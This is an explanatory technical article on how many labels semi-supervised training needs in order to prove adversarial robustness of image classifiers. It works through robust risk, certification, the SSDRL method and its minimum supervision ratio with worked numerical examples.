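# How Much Labelled Data Semi-Supervised Learning Needs for Certified Adversarial Robustness

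## What a robustness guarantee is, and what labels contribute to it

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters its input to mislead it. Around 2013, two research groups independently found that trained classifiers could misclassify inputs barely different from ones they got right. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example and the alteration an adversarial perturbation. Such perturbations take little computation to find, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains, but they rarely occur by chance, so a model can pass every ordinary test and still be easy to fool.

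Training a model to resist adversarial examples takes a lot of data, in some settings provably far more than ordinary accuracy does. The labels, which are the correct answers that people attach to training examples, are the expensive part, while unlabelled images cost almost nothing. How many labels a developer can leave out depends on what exactly they want to prove about the model's worst-case error, and papers use "robust" and "certified" for claims of quite different strength.

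### Perturbation sets and robust risk

A guarantee has to specify in advance what the adversary may do. It usually does this with a perturbation set B(x), which contains every input that the adversary may substitute for x. For images, B(x) normally contains every image within some distance ε of the original. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. The common limit there is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which means that each of the 3,072 numbers making up an image may change by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. The other common choice is Euclidean distance, the ℓ2 norm, which limits the combined change across the whole image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1 could change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

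Write f for the classifier, y for the correct label of x, and P for the probability over a fresh example from the data distribution. Standard error is the familiar error rate on unaltered inputs:

standard error = P( f(x) ≠ y )

Robust risk counts an example as an error if the adversary has any winning move:

robust risk = P( f(x′) ≠ y for at least one x′ in B(x) )

The robust risk can never be smaller than the standard error, because x itself belongs to B(x). Some theories replace right-or-wrong with a general loss, and the robust risk is then the expected value of the largest loss within B(x). *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data* (Najafi, Maeda and colleagues, 2019) lets the adversary shift the whole data distribution by a limited average amount, so the adversary can move some images a long way and leave others alone. This adversary can also move every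 image by no more than the limit, so a bound against it also covers an adversary that must stay within the limit on each image.

### Training with labels missing

In semi-supervised learning, only some of the training examples have labels. A common way to use the rest is to train a model on the labelled examples, use it to predict labels for the unlabelled ones, and train again on all the examples. These predicted labels, called pseudo-labels, can be hard ("cat") or soft (80% cat, 20% dog).

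The supervision ratio, η, is the fraction of training examples that are labelled. Najafi and colleagues kept the labels of 4,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and treated the rest as unlabelled, so η was 8%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they kept 1,000 of 73,257 labels, so η was about 1.4%.

These counts include only training labels. CIFAR-10 also has 10,000 labelled test images, and researchers sometimes use labels for tuning. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) also trained with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, but they set aside another 10,000 training images for validation.

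### Three kinds of claim

A risk guarantee is a proven upper bound on the robust risk over the whole data distribution, which holds with a stated probability, say 95%, over the random draw of the training sample. It bounds an average, so it doesn't show whether any particular image is safe. Proofs of this kind start from the loss on the training data and add an allowance for sampling error. For an unlabelled example, the true loss is unknown. If the learner fills in whichever label best fits its own model, the measured loss will tend to be too low, and if it is too low by more than the allowance, the bound is false. This is why Najafi and colleagues attach a condition on the supervision ratio to their guarantee.

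Certifying a prediction at a single input x, by contrast, does not require the correct label y. For example, a linear classifier with two classes predicts according to the sign of w·x + b. The distance from x to the decision boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, and no smaller ℓ2 perturbation can change the prediction. This formula does not include y. Cohen and colleagues certify large neural networks using randomized smoothing (a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input), and their certification procedure does not use y either. Both methods prove only that the prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues point out that if the model is confidently wrong at x, the certificate guarantees that it stays confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

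Labels are needed to measure how often the stable predictions are also correct. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which it has a certificate at the chosen distance. One of Cohen and colleagues' models for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, had a standard accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. The model classified the other 18% of images correctly, but the procedure could not certify those predictions at that distance. Missing training labels can lead to more wrong answers or smaller certified distances, but they cannot make any of these certificates untrue.

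Certified accuracy is measured on a test set, but it can be used to bound the robust risk over the whole distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of random samples, the robust risk is at most the certified error on 10,000 fresh test images plus about 1.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. This requires 10,000 labels that were not used in training. Theories that derive a risk guarantee from the training data do not need these extra labels, but their guarantees are harder to prove.

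Attack-tested accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under particular attacks. This is the weakest of the three claims, since a failed attack does not show that a better one would fail. For the same model and perturbation set, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true worst-case accuracy and attack-tested accuracy is an upper bound (*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, 2025). These upper bounds tend to fall over time. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) reported 62.5% for their CIFAR-10 model under the strongest attack they tried. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists the same model at 59.53% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks. AutoAttack lowered almost all of the originally published figures, according to the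 abstract of *RobustBench*, and the leaderboard's maintainers still invite stronger attacks tailored to individual models.

Missing training labels affect both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack through the quality of the model. The damage can be mild. When Uesato and colleagues deliberately mislabelled half of the examples, accuracy under attack fell by less than ten points.

### Splitting the robust risk

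A short derivation explains both that mildness and the original hope that unlabelled data would help. Suppose the adversary can win on an example (x, y), so that f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in B(x). Either the classifier was already wrong at x, and the example counts towards the standard error, or it was right at x, so that f(x) = y. In that second case f(x′) differs from f(x), and the perturbation has changed the prediction. Every robust error therefore falls under at least one of two headings, and adding up their probabilities gives

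robust risk ≤ P( f(x) ≠ y ) + P( f(x′) ≠ f(x) for at least one x′ in B(x) )

The first term is the standard error. The second is the classifier's instability, which does not contain the label y, so a developer can work on it using only unlabelled images.

For example, suppose a classifier gets 80 of 1,000 images wrong, and an allowed perturbation can change its prediction on 240, including 50 of those 80. The robust error includes the 80 wrong images and the 190 that are right but unstable, so it is 27%. The inequality gives 8% + 24% = 32%, which is 5 points too high because it double-counts the 50 images that are both wrong and unstable.

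Avoiding that double counting requires labels. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) shows that the robust error exactly equals the standard error plus a "boundary error", the share of examples that the classifier gets right but that an allowed perturbation can push across the decision boundary. In the example, that is 8% + 19%. Finding the 190 images that make up the 19% requires knowing which predictions were right, so both terms depend on labels.

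In practice, most robust error is boundary error, the part that needs no labels. Uesato and colleagues cite an earlier model with 87% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 46% under attack. Its standard error is 13 points, and another 41 points come from predictions that were right until the image was perturbed. Newer models have narrowed the gap, but boundary error is still the larger part. The most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel (2026) compared at the 8/255 limit in *VanillaBench* has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack. That leaves 6.4 points of standard error and at least 18.3 points of boundary error, since a stronger attack might find more.

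Four groups, including Carmon et al., Najafi et al. and Uesato et al., pursued the idea independently in 2019. Carmon et al. were optimistic because stability around natural inputs should not inherently require labels, and because classifiers trained on the labelled data are already accurate, though fragile, and so should produce good pseudo-labels. However, adding unlabelled images is not enough by itself. When the same group used pseudo-labels in ordinary training, without trying to reduce instability, the model reached 96.4% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack.

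The fourth group, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, turned the inequality into a simple risk guarantee for two-class problems. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n labelled examples,

robust risk ≤ instability + training error + complexity + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

The training error here is the ordinary error rate on the labelled examples, without an adversary. Complexity measures how well the chosen family of models can fit random labels. At δ = 5%, the last term falls from 6.4 percentage points with 4,000 labels to 1.8 with 50,000. A network flexible enough to fit any random labelling of the training images pushes the complexity term to 1, and an upper bound above 1 on an error rate is worthless. The instability term is the true value over the whole distribution, so estimating it requires a further allowance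 for sampling error. An attack that misses some perturbations will underestimate this term, so a real guarantee requires certificates for it.

Unlabelled data, however plentiful, is not enough on its own either. Zhang and colleagues construct a case where the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the correct label flips at intervals of length ε. A classifier that always answers "positive" is perfectly stable but wrong half the time. The classifier that follows the labels exactly makes no errors on unperturbed inputs, but an adversary can make it fail on every input by moving that input into a neighbouring interval. A simpler problem is that swapping the names of two classes throughout a classifier's output leaves its instability unchanged, so only labels can show which version is right.

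### A proportion or a count

Some labels are therefore necessary, and researchers express the requirement as either a proportion or a count. Najafi and colleagues' risk guarantee holds when the proportion η is at least a threshold they call the minimum supervision ratio. Carmon and colleagues use a simple statistical model of the data, in which the number of labels that allows non-trivial standard accuracy is also enough for high robust accuracy, given sufficiently many unlabelled examples.

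These two forms can give different answers. Suppose the threshold is 5% in the earlier example of 4,000 labels among 50,000 images. The supervision ratio is 8%, so the condition holds. Adding 450,000 unlabelled images from the same source reduces the ratio to 0.8%, and the condition then fails unless the larger sample also lowers the threshold far enough. A requirement of 4,000 labels would still be met. Similar ratios can also involve very different numbers of labels. Carmon and colleagues trained on 50,000 labelled and 500,000 unlabelled images, a ratio of 9%, which is close to the 8% of Najafi and colleagues but with more than twelve times as many labels.

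A developer who fell below the threshold by adding unlabelled images could get back above it by discarding them. Extra data cannot hurt a learner that can ignore it, so a minimum proportion of labelled data probably reflects how a particular method uses unlabelled examples more than how much information the task requires.

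## Training against the worst case when most labels are missing

The guarantee that requires a minimum proportion of labels applies to a method called semi-supervised distributionally robust learning (SSDRL). Najafi and colleagues based it on a supervised method that Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) proposed in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. Both methods train a classifier on the most damaging changes an adversary could make to the training data within a set limit. SSDRL also has to assume something about the label of each unlabelled image, which is why its guarantee depends on the proportion of labels.

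### The adversary's budget

The adversary starts from a distribution Q of images with labels and may replace it with any distribution P that is close enough. Closeness here means Wasserstein distance, which measures the work needed to rearrange one distribution into another, as if each were a pile of sand. Moving one unit of sand from z to z′ costs c(z, z′), and the distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan:

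W_c(P, Q) = inf over π of E_π[ c(z, z′) ]

Here π ranges over every joint distribution of z and z′ with marginals P and Q. Each z consists of an image x and a label y. Najafi and colleagues, like Sinha and colleagues, set the cost to the squared Euclidean distance between the two images if the labels match and to infinity if they differ, so the adversary can alter images but not their labels.

The Wasserstein ball B_ε(Q) contains every distribution P with W_c(P, Q) ≤ ε. With this cost, ε limits the average squared distance that images move, unlike the per-image limits used for attacks on CIFAR-10. At ε = 0.25, the adversary can move every image by 0.5, a quarter of the images by 1, or one image in a hundred by 5.

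Searching this ball for the worst distribution looks hopeless, because it contains infinitely many distributions with no simple description. The way around this is to charge the adversary for distance instead of limiting it. Let γ be the price of one unit of cost, and define the adversarial loss of an example as the most the adversary can achieve there after paying:

φ_γ(x, y) = max over x′ of [ ℓ(x′, y) − γ‖x′ − x‖² ]

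Staying put is free, so φ_γ is never smaller than the ordinary loss ℓ(x, y). The definition also implies that ℓ(x′, y) ≤ φ_γ(x, y) + γ‖x′ − x‖² for every x′. Averaging both sides over whatever plan the adversary follows, and using the fact that the average squared distance is at most ε, gives

worst-case loss over B_ε(Q) ≤ γε + E_Q[ φ_γ(x, y) ]

The inequality holds for every γ ≥ 0. Sinha and colleagues prove a duality theorem showing that, for convex, continuous costs, it becomes an equality at the best choice of γ. The dual form replaces the single search over distributions with a separate search around each training example.

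As a simple case, suppose that the loss on every image rises by 2 for each unit of distance in the worst direction. At γ = 5, moving an image by d raises its loss by 2d and incurs a penalty of 5d², so the adversary does best at d = 0.2, for a net gain of 0.2. If ε = 0.04, then γε adds another 0.2, and the right-hand side is the ordinary loss plus 0.4. The adversary can achieve exactly that increase by moving every image by 0.2, which uses the whole budget. Here γε cancels the distance penalty subtracted in φ_γ. At γ = 10, the right-hand side is the ordinary loss plus 0.5, a valid but looser bound.

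In practice, researchers usually choose γ before ε. Sinha and colleagues fix γ, train the model, and then calculate the budget they trained against by averaging the cost of the perturbations they found. A higher γ means smaller perturbations. Fixing γ also makes γε a constant. Saberi, Movasaghinia and colleagues (2023) note in *Out-Of-Domain Unlabeled Data Improves Generalization* that this term can be dropped when looking for the best model. It must be kept when the value of the objective is used as a bound on the risk.

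### Filling in the missing labels

The adversarial loss requires a label y, which most of the training images lack. Najafi and colleagues first define the set of all distributions consistent with a partly labelled dataset. Each of the n training images has a weight of 1/n. A labelled image puts all of its weight on its known label, while an unlabelled image may divide its weight among the labels in any way. For CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the set covers every possible labelling of the other 46,000 images, including soft labellings and the true one.

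Training then has to choose one distribution S from this set as well as the model's parameters θ. SSDRL chooses both to make the worst-case loss small:

min over θ and S of { max over P in B_ε(S) of E_P[ℓ] + ((1 − η)/λ) · H(S) }

H(S) is the average Shannon entropy of the labels that S assigns to the unlabelled images. Entropy measures uncertainty. It is zero for a hard label and largest when all labels are equally likely. The optimism parameter λ is negative here, so the second term rewards uncertain labels. The closer λ is to zero, the larger the reward and the softer the labels. Without this reward, the procedure would give each image the single label that best fit the current model, and the model could train on its own mistakes.

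The minimisation over S looks as though it requires a search through all possible labellings. It has an exact solution, however, because once γ is fixed each image's labels can be chosen separately. The result is the soft minimum of the adversarial losses over the |Y| possible labels:

softmin_λ(q) = (1/λ) · log( (1/|Y|) Σ_y e^(λ·q_y) )

Suppose there are only two classes, cat and dog, and an unlabelled image has an adversarial loss of 0.1 if it is a cat and 2.3 if it is a dog. At λ = −1, the soft minimum is −log((e^−0.1 + e^−2.3)/2), or about 0.69. The table also lists the soft label that each setting implies, with weights proportional to e^(λ·q_y).

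| λ | Soft minimum of 0.1 and 2.3 | Weight on "cat" | Weight on "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 0.1 | 100% | 0% |
| −1 | 0.69 | 90% | 10% |
| 0 | 1.2 | 50% | 50% |
| +1 | 1.71 | 10% | 90% |
| +∞ | 2.3 | 0% | 100% |

The soft minimum equals the minimum when λ is minus infinity, the average when λ is zero, and the maximum when λ is plus infinity. Positive values of λ have no counterpart in the original problem, where the learner picks the labels, because they correspond to letting an opponent pick them. Najafi and colleagues allow positive values because their guarantee sometimes requires pessimism about the missing labels.

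The factor 1/|Y| keeps the result between the smallest and the largest loss. Without it, the soft minimum at λ = −1 would be about −0.005, lower than the loss under either label. The factor changes the objective only by a constant, so it doesn't affect which model is best, but it does affect any bound computed from the objective.

Putting the pieces together gives the quantity that SSDRL minimises:

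R̂(θ) = (1/n) Σ_labelled φ_γ(x_i, y_i) + (1/n) Σ_unlabelled softmin_λ over y of φ_γ(x_i, y) + γε

This formula weights every image equally, labelled or not. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, the extra 450,000 unlabelled images raise the share of weight on guessed labels from 92% to 99.2%. Training could then select a bad model that fits the guessed labels well, because its losses on the labelled images have little effect on the total. The minimum supervision ratio is a proportion of labelled images high enough to prevent this.

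Equal weighting is a design choice. Saberi, Najafi and colleagues later averaged the labelled and unlabelled losses separately and multiplied the unlabelled average by a user-set weight, so adding unlabelled images does not reduce the weight of the labelled ones. Their objective keeps the adversarial loss φ_γ, but for unlabelled images it allows a different value of γ and replaces the soft minimum with the model's own hard prediction.

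### What the optimism parameter does to an ordinary classifier

The effect of a given λ depends on the loss function. Most neural classifiers use the log loss, which is −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Suppose γ is infinite, so that the adversary cannot move any data point and φ_γ equals the ordinary loss. Then e^(−loss) is the predicted probability. At λ = −1, the sum inside the soft minimum is the total probability of all the labels, which is always 1, so the soft minimum equals log|Y| whatever the model predicts.

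The losses in the table are roughly those of a model that assigns "cat" a probability of 90%, and 0.69 is log 2. A model that assigned it only 60% would also get 0.69. At this setting, the unlabelled images do not affect training when there is no adversary.

When the adversary can move images, it raises the loss under each label y by some gain g_y ≥ 0. Writing p_y for the probability the model gives to label y on the unaltered image, the unlabelled term becomes

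log|Y| − log( Σ_y p_y · e^(−g_y) )

This equals log|Y| if the adversary gains nothing under any label, and is larger otherwise. For a classifier with log loss, unlabelled images at λ = −1 therefore only add a penalty for whatever the adversary can gain near them. Minimising that penalty is close to reducing the instability term in the earlier split of the robust risk. Najafi and colleagues used λ = −1 by default, on networks that end in a softmax layer, which is normally paired with log loss. They explain the choice as a degree of trust in the network's own soft labels.

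Other values of λ affect the predictions even without an adversary. Below −1, the unlabelled term falls as the model becomes more confident, so training rewards confidence whether or not it is justified. Above −1, the term is smallest when the model gives every label the same probability. This includes values between −1 and 0, which Najafi and colleagues call optimistic. At plus infinity, the term pushes the predictions strongly towards equal probabilities, and the labelled images have to counteract this.

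### The training algorithm

SSDRL trains by stochastic gradient descent, with an extra search inside each step:

1. Draw a random batch of training images.
2. For each labelled image, start from the image itself and take a few gradient steps that increase ℓ(x′, y) − γ‖x′ − x‖². The result is an altered image that approximately attains φ_γ.
3. For each unlabelled image, repeat this search once for every possible label, which produces |Y| altered images.
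4. Weight the possible labels of each unlabelled image in proportion to e^(λφ_γ), as in the table.
5. Compute the gradient of the ordinary loss at all the altered images, average it using these weights, and update θ.

Under suitable conditions, Danskin's theorem gives the gradient of a maximum with respect to θ as the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. The update in step 5 can therefore treat the altered images as fixed. Step 4 is repeated each time an image comes up, so the soft labels change with the model and there is no separate pseudo-labelling stage.

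The searches account for most of the cost. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, one pass through the data takes 4,000 searches for the labelled images and 460,000 for the rest, compared with 50,000 for the supervised method on a fully labelled dataset. In general the cost is at most

η + |Y|(1 − η)

times that of the supervised method, which here is 9.28. Najafi and colleagues describe their cost as only slightly above that of supervised rivals when the number of classes is moderate, which seems generous for a ninefold increase. The supervised method is itself slow. Sinha and colleagues put it at 5 to 10 times the cost of ordinary training, so SSDRL could take roughly 50 to 90 times as long as a model trained without an adversary. With 1,000 classes and the same 8% of labels, the factor over the supervised method would be about 920.

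Najafi and colleagues offer a fast version, F-SSDRL, which considers only the few labels with the smallest ordinary losses for each unlabelled image. With two labels per image, the CIFAR-10 factor would fall from 9.28 to 1.92. Discarding the labels with large losses also tends to lower the average loss over those that remain, so the fast version is more optimistic than the full method at the same λ.

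### How fast training converges

The function climbed in steps 2 and 3 should have a single peak so that the search is reliable. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the image changes by at most L_zz per unit of distance. The penalty −γc curves downward with strength at least γ. If γ > L_zz, this outweighs any upward curvature in the loss, so ℓ − γc is strongly concave and gradient ascent converges quickly to the true maximum.

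The convergence theorem requires this condition everywhere, for all images and all parameters. It also requires the loss to have Lipschitz gradients in both the image and the parameters (gradients that change at a bounded rate), and the gradient in the parameters to have a norm of at most σ. Under these assumptions, with a suitable fixed step size and one example per step, the squared gradient of the objective after T steps satisfies

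average of E‖∇R̂‖² ≤ 4σ² √( (ΔR̂/T) · ( B/σ² + (1 − η)|λ||Y| ) ) + Cδ

ΔR̂ is the difference between the objective's value at the start and at a local minimum. B and C are constants that depend on γ and the smoothness of the loss, and δ is the error left in the inner search. The first term shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many steps.

Missing labels affect the speed of training through the term (1 − η)|λ||Y|. This is zero for a fully labelled dataset and 9.2 for CIFAR-10 with 8% of labels at λ = −1. Removing the remaining labels would raise it only to 10, so the speed of training doesn't set a meaningful minimum number of labels. However, a large |λ| slows convergence. At λ = ±∞, where the labels are hard, Najafi and colleagues show that training still converges with suitable step sizes, but they give no rate. The obvious upper limit on the number of steps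 grows exponentially with the number of unlabelled images.

Training can reach a small gradient without finding the best model. If the loss is strictly convex in θ, the SSDRL objective is convex for every λ above a certain negative threshold, so any stationary point is the global minimum. At λ = −∞, the objective involves a minimum of several convex functions, which may not be convex. With neural networks, the objective is not convex in the parameters at any λ.

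### Older methods as special cases

If every image is labelled (η = 1), the sum over unlabelled images disappears and SSDRL becomes the method of Sinha and colleagues. If γ is infinite, the adversary disappears and SSDRL becomes an older semi-supervised method, with λ determining which one.

At λ = −∞, the method is pseudo-labelling with hard labels. *Contrastive Pessimistic Likelihood Estimation for Semi-Supervised Classification* (Loog, 2015) traces the objective behind pseudo-labelling to Hartley and Rao, who proposed in 1968 trying every possible labelling and keeping the one with the highest likelihood. Because the number of labellings grows exponentially with the number of unlabelled examples, later researchers alternated between labelling the data and retraining the model.

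At λ = −1 the method is expectation-maximisation (EM), which uses soft labels. EM usually fits a model of how images and labels arise together, with loss −log p(x, y). Summing e^(−loss) over the labels then gives p(x), the probability of the image, so the model can improve by making the unlabelled images more probable. A classifier that models only the probability of the label given the image cannot improve this way, which is why unlabelled images have no effect on it at λ = −1 without an adversary. Loog warns that both EM and pseudo-labelling can get much worse as unlabelled data accumulates, often because no model in the chosen family fits the data properly.

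Najafi and colleagues write that λ = +∞ coincides with Loog's own method. That is only half right. Loog's learner is pessimistic in the same sense, since it assumes the least favourable labels for the unlabelled data. But what it maximises is its improvement over the supervised model θ_sup, which learns from the labelled data alone:

max over θ of min over soft labels q of [ L(θ; q) − L(θ_sup; q) ]

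L is the log-likelihood of all the data under the labels q. The learner can always choose θ = θ_sup, which makes the difference zero whatever the labels are. The best θ must therefore do at least as well as the supervised model on the training data with its true labels. SSDRL at λ = +∞ omits the subtraction, so it lacks this guarantee.

Even with the subtraction, pessimism may not improve on the supervised classifier. Loog proved a strict improvement for linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that models each class as a Gaussian. *The Pessimistic Limits and Possibilities of Margin-based Losses in Semi-supervised Learning* (Krijthe and Loog, 2016) then showed that no such improvement is possible for a large family of linear classifiers, which includes logistic regression and support vector machines. In these methods, the loss falls steadily as an example moves further onto the correct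 side of the boundary. Any change to the supervised classifier therefore raises the loss of an unlabelled point under one of its two labels, or leaves it unchanged, and the worst-case labelling gives every point that label. The loss on the labelled data also rises, since the supervised classifier had already minimised it. The only safe choice is to keep the supervised classifier.

### Where the conditions fail

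The requirement γ > L_zz restricts the theory to small perturbations, because a large penalty γ keeps the adversary's changes small. Sinha and colleagues checked the requirement on MNIST handwritten digits, using a small network with smooth activations. With γ at about 0.37, the value used for their main results, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. When they halved γ to allow a stronger adversary, strong concavity failed for more than 10%. They acknowledge that for large perturbations their method becomes a heuristic like the other methods, and in their tests it did worse than those methods against strong attacks.

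Many networks fail the condition however large the penalty on perturbations is. The common ReLU activation outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero and no finite L_zz exists. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation for a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists. They recommend smooth alternatives such as the exponential linear unit (ELU).

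Najafi and colleagues used ELUs for MNIST. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, they used leaky ReLUs, whose slope jumps from 0.1 to 1, and max-pooling, which adds more kinks. Their convergence theorem therefore does not cover the networks they trained on the two harder datasets.

The theorem that bounds the robust risk requires only that the loss be continuous and bounded, so kinks do not invalidate it. But it applies to the exact minimiser of the objective, and the bound uses the exact value of the objective there. Gradient descent on a deep network is not guaranteed to find that minimiser. And if the inner search stops at a local maximum below the global one, it underestimates φ_γ, and the computed value may be too low to be a valid bound.

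## The smallest proportion of labels for which the guarantee holds

A low value of the SSDRL objective can mean that the model is robust, or only that the guessed labels give it a lower loss than the true labels would. Najafi and colleagues use the minimum supervision ratio (MSR) to rule out the second possibility.

The MSR depends on the family of classifiers, the data distribution, the optimism parameter λ and a safety margin ζ for sampling error. Its definition is hard to grasp at first. According to the NeurIPS 2019 meta-review of Najafi and colleagues, reviewers wanted more explanation of the theoretical concepts. After the definition below, a toy problem with two classifiers clarifies most of these concepts.

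### When guessed labels understate the loss

Let φ(x, y) be a classifier's adversarial loss on input x under label y. The first quantity in the definition, ρ, is the average amount by which the soft minimum over all possible labels exceeds the loss under the true label:

ρ_λ(φ) = E[ softmin_λ φ(x, ·) ] − E[ φ(x, y) ]

With unlimited data, a fraction η of it labelled, the objective settles at

η·E[φ] + (1 − η)·E[softmin_λ φ] + γε = E[φ] + (1 − η)·ρ_λ(φ) + γε

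The duality argument behind SSDRL shows that E[φ] + γε is an upper bound on the robust risk. If ρ_λ(φ) is zero or positive, the objective is at least as large, so it is also an upper bound. If ρ_λ(φ) is negative, the objective is smaller than E[φ] + γε by (1 − η)·|ρ_λ(φ)| and may be lower than the robust risk.

Suppose a classifier's adversarial loss on every image is 0.1 under the label it predicts and 2.3 under the other. At λ = −1 the soft minimum is 0.69, which is 0.59 too high when the prediction is correct and 1.61 too low when it is wrong. These errors cancel on average if about 73% of predictions are correct, so ρ is non-negative at that accuracy or above. The required accuracy falls to 50% at λ = 0 and rises to 100% at λ = −∞, where the soft minimum becomes the smaller loss and so never exceeds the loss under the correct label.

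### From four quantities to one ratio

Training selects the classifier with the lowest objective, so the guarantee only needs ρ to be non-negative for that one classifier. Nobody knows beforehand which one it will be. Najafi and colleagues therefore divide the family of classifiers, Φ, into a group ψ on which the objective is a valid bound and a remainder on which it may not be. They then ask how many labels it takes to keep training from selecting anything in the remainder. This requires three more quantities, in which φ* is the classifier in Φ with the lowest expected adversarial loss:

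- Λ(ψ) is the smallest λ at which every classifier in ψ has ρ_λ ≥ 0. A group qualifies at a given λ if Λ(ψ) ≤ λ.
- GAP(ψ) is the least by which the expected adversarial loss of a classifier outside ψ exceeds that of φ*: GAP(ψ) = inf over φ outside ψ of E[φ − φ*].
- Γ(ψ; λ) compares ρ in the same way: Γ(ψ; λ) = inf over φ outside ψ of ρ_λ(φ) − ρ_λ(φ*). A negative value means that guessed labels favour some outsider over φ*, relative to their true losses.

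For any classifier φ outside ψ, the expected objective exceeds that of φ* by

E[φ − φ*] + (1 − η)·( ρ_λ(φ) − ρ_λ(φ*) ) ≥ GAP(ψ) + (1 − η)·Γ(ψ; λ)

To keep outsiders from winning, even after sampling error, this difference should be at least the margin ζ:

GAP(ψ) + (1 − η)·Γ(ψ; λ) ≥ ζ

When Γ is negative, solving for η gives

η ≥ 1 − (GAP(ψ) − ζ) / (−Γ(ψ; λ))

The MSR is the smallest such threshold over all qualifying groups, with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1:

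MSR(λ, ζ) = inf over ψ with Λ(ψ) ≤ λ of h( 1 − (GAP(ψ) − ζ) / u(−Γ(ψ; λ)) )

Here u(t) = max(t, 0) and h(t) = min(1, u(t)). If Γ is zero or positive, the denominator is zero, and the threshold is 0 when GAP is greater than ζ and 1 when GAP is less than ζ. If no group qualifies, the MSR is 1. No classifier lies outside the whole family Φ, so by convention GAP(Φ) is infinite and Γ(Φ; λ) is zero.

Raising the margin ζ never lowers the threshold for any group, so it never lowers the MSR. At λ = +∞, the MSR is zero for every margin. The soft minimum is then the largest of the losses, which is at least the loss under the true label, so every classifier has ρ ≥ 0. The whole family therefore qualifies as ψ, and training cannot select an invalid classifier. The whole family also qualifies at any finite λ ≥ Λ(Φ), so the MSR is zero there too.

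### Two classifiers and two labels

Suppose the family contains only two classifiers and there are two possible labels. For every input, the good classifier has an adversarial loss of 0.1 on the true label and 2.3 on the other. The bad classifier has the same losses on half the inputs and the reverse on the other half.

The expected adversarial loss is 0.1 for the good classifier and 1.2 for the bad one. Both assign the same pair of losses to every image, so their soft minimums are equal at every λ. If ψ contains only the good classifier, then GAP is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1 and Γ is −1.1. The good classifier has ρ ≥ 0 at every λ, while the bad one needs λ ≥ 0. For negative λ, the only useful group is therefore the good classifier alone, and

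MSR = 1 − (1.1 − ζ)/1.1 = ζ/1.1

for margins up to 1.1. At ζ = 0.11, that is 10%. Unlabelled images cannot separate the two classifiers here, so the labelled images have to supply the whole margin. Once λ reaches zero, both classifiers belong to ψ and the MSR drops to 0.

An MSR of zero does not mean the problem can be solved without labels. At λ = 0 with no labelled images, both classifiers have an objective of 1.2 (leaving out γε), and training might select either. The bound of 1.2 would hold for both, but it would not help to find the good one.

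If the bad classifier is instead overconfident, with losses of 0 and 3, and the zero-loss label is wrong on half the inputs, its expected adversarial loss rises to 1.5 and GAP is 1.4. But at λ = −∞, each unlabelled image contributes 0 for the overconfident classifier and 0.1 for the good one, so Γ is now −1.5. The MSR is then (0.1 + ζ)/1.5, or 14% at the same margin.

With 5% of labels, the objective at λ = −∞ would be 0.1 for the good classifier and 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075 for the overconfident one. Training would select the overconfident classifier, and the objective would be a twentieth of that classifier's true adversarial loss. With 10% of labels, the good classifier's objective would be lower by 0.05, which is less than the margin, so an unlucky sample could still lead training to select the overconfident one.

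| λ | MSR with the bad classifier | MSR with the overconfident classifier |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 10% | 14% |
| −1 | 10% | 10.6% |
| −0.5 | 10% | 2.9% |
| 0 or more | 0% | 0% |

Softer labels help against the overconfident classifier because they give some weight to its loss of 3. The proportion of labels it requires falls to zero at a λ of about −0.4, even though the objective still understates its loss there. At that value, unlabelled images penalise the classifier enough that training would not select it.

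The word "minimum" is slightly misleading, since the MSR is sufficient for the guarantee but not always necessary. If the family contains all three classifiers and λ is −∞, a ratio of 14% would exclude the two worse ones. The formula gives 34% because it takes GAP from the bad classifier (1.1) and Γ from the overconfident one (−1.5), as if both values belonged to a single classifier.

### More pessimism does not always mean fewer labels

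In the examples above, the MSR decreases as λ rises, but this is not true in general, although Najafi and colleagues state that it is. Raising λ allows more groups to qualify, because the soft minimum never falls as λ increases. But it also changes Γ, which can rise or fall.

Suppose a good classifier has an adversarial loss of 0.1 on the true label and 10 on the other, while a bad one has losses of 2 and 1. At λ = −∞, an unlabelled image contributes 0.1 for the good classifier and 1 for the bad one, so the MSR is zero at ζ = 0.11. At λ = 0, the contributions are 5.05 and 1.5. The good classifier now has the higher loss because it is confident, even though its confidence is justified, and the MSR is 67%. The MSR rises towards 82% as λ grows and drops to zero only at λ = +∞.

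The MSR does fall as λ increases if every rival's expected soft minimum rises by at least as much as that of φ*. Γ can then only increase, which lowers the threshold for each group, and there are more groups to choose from.

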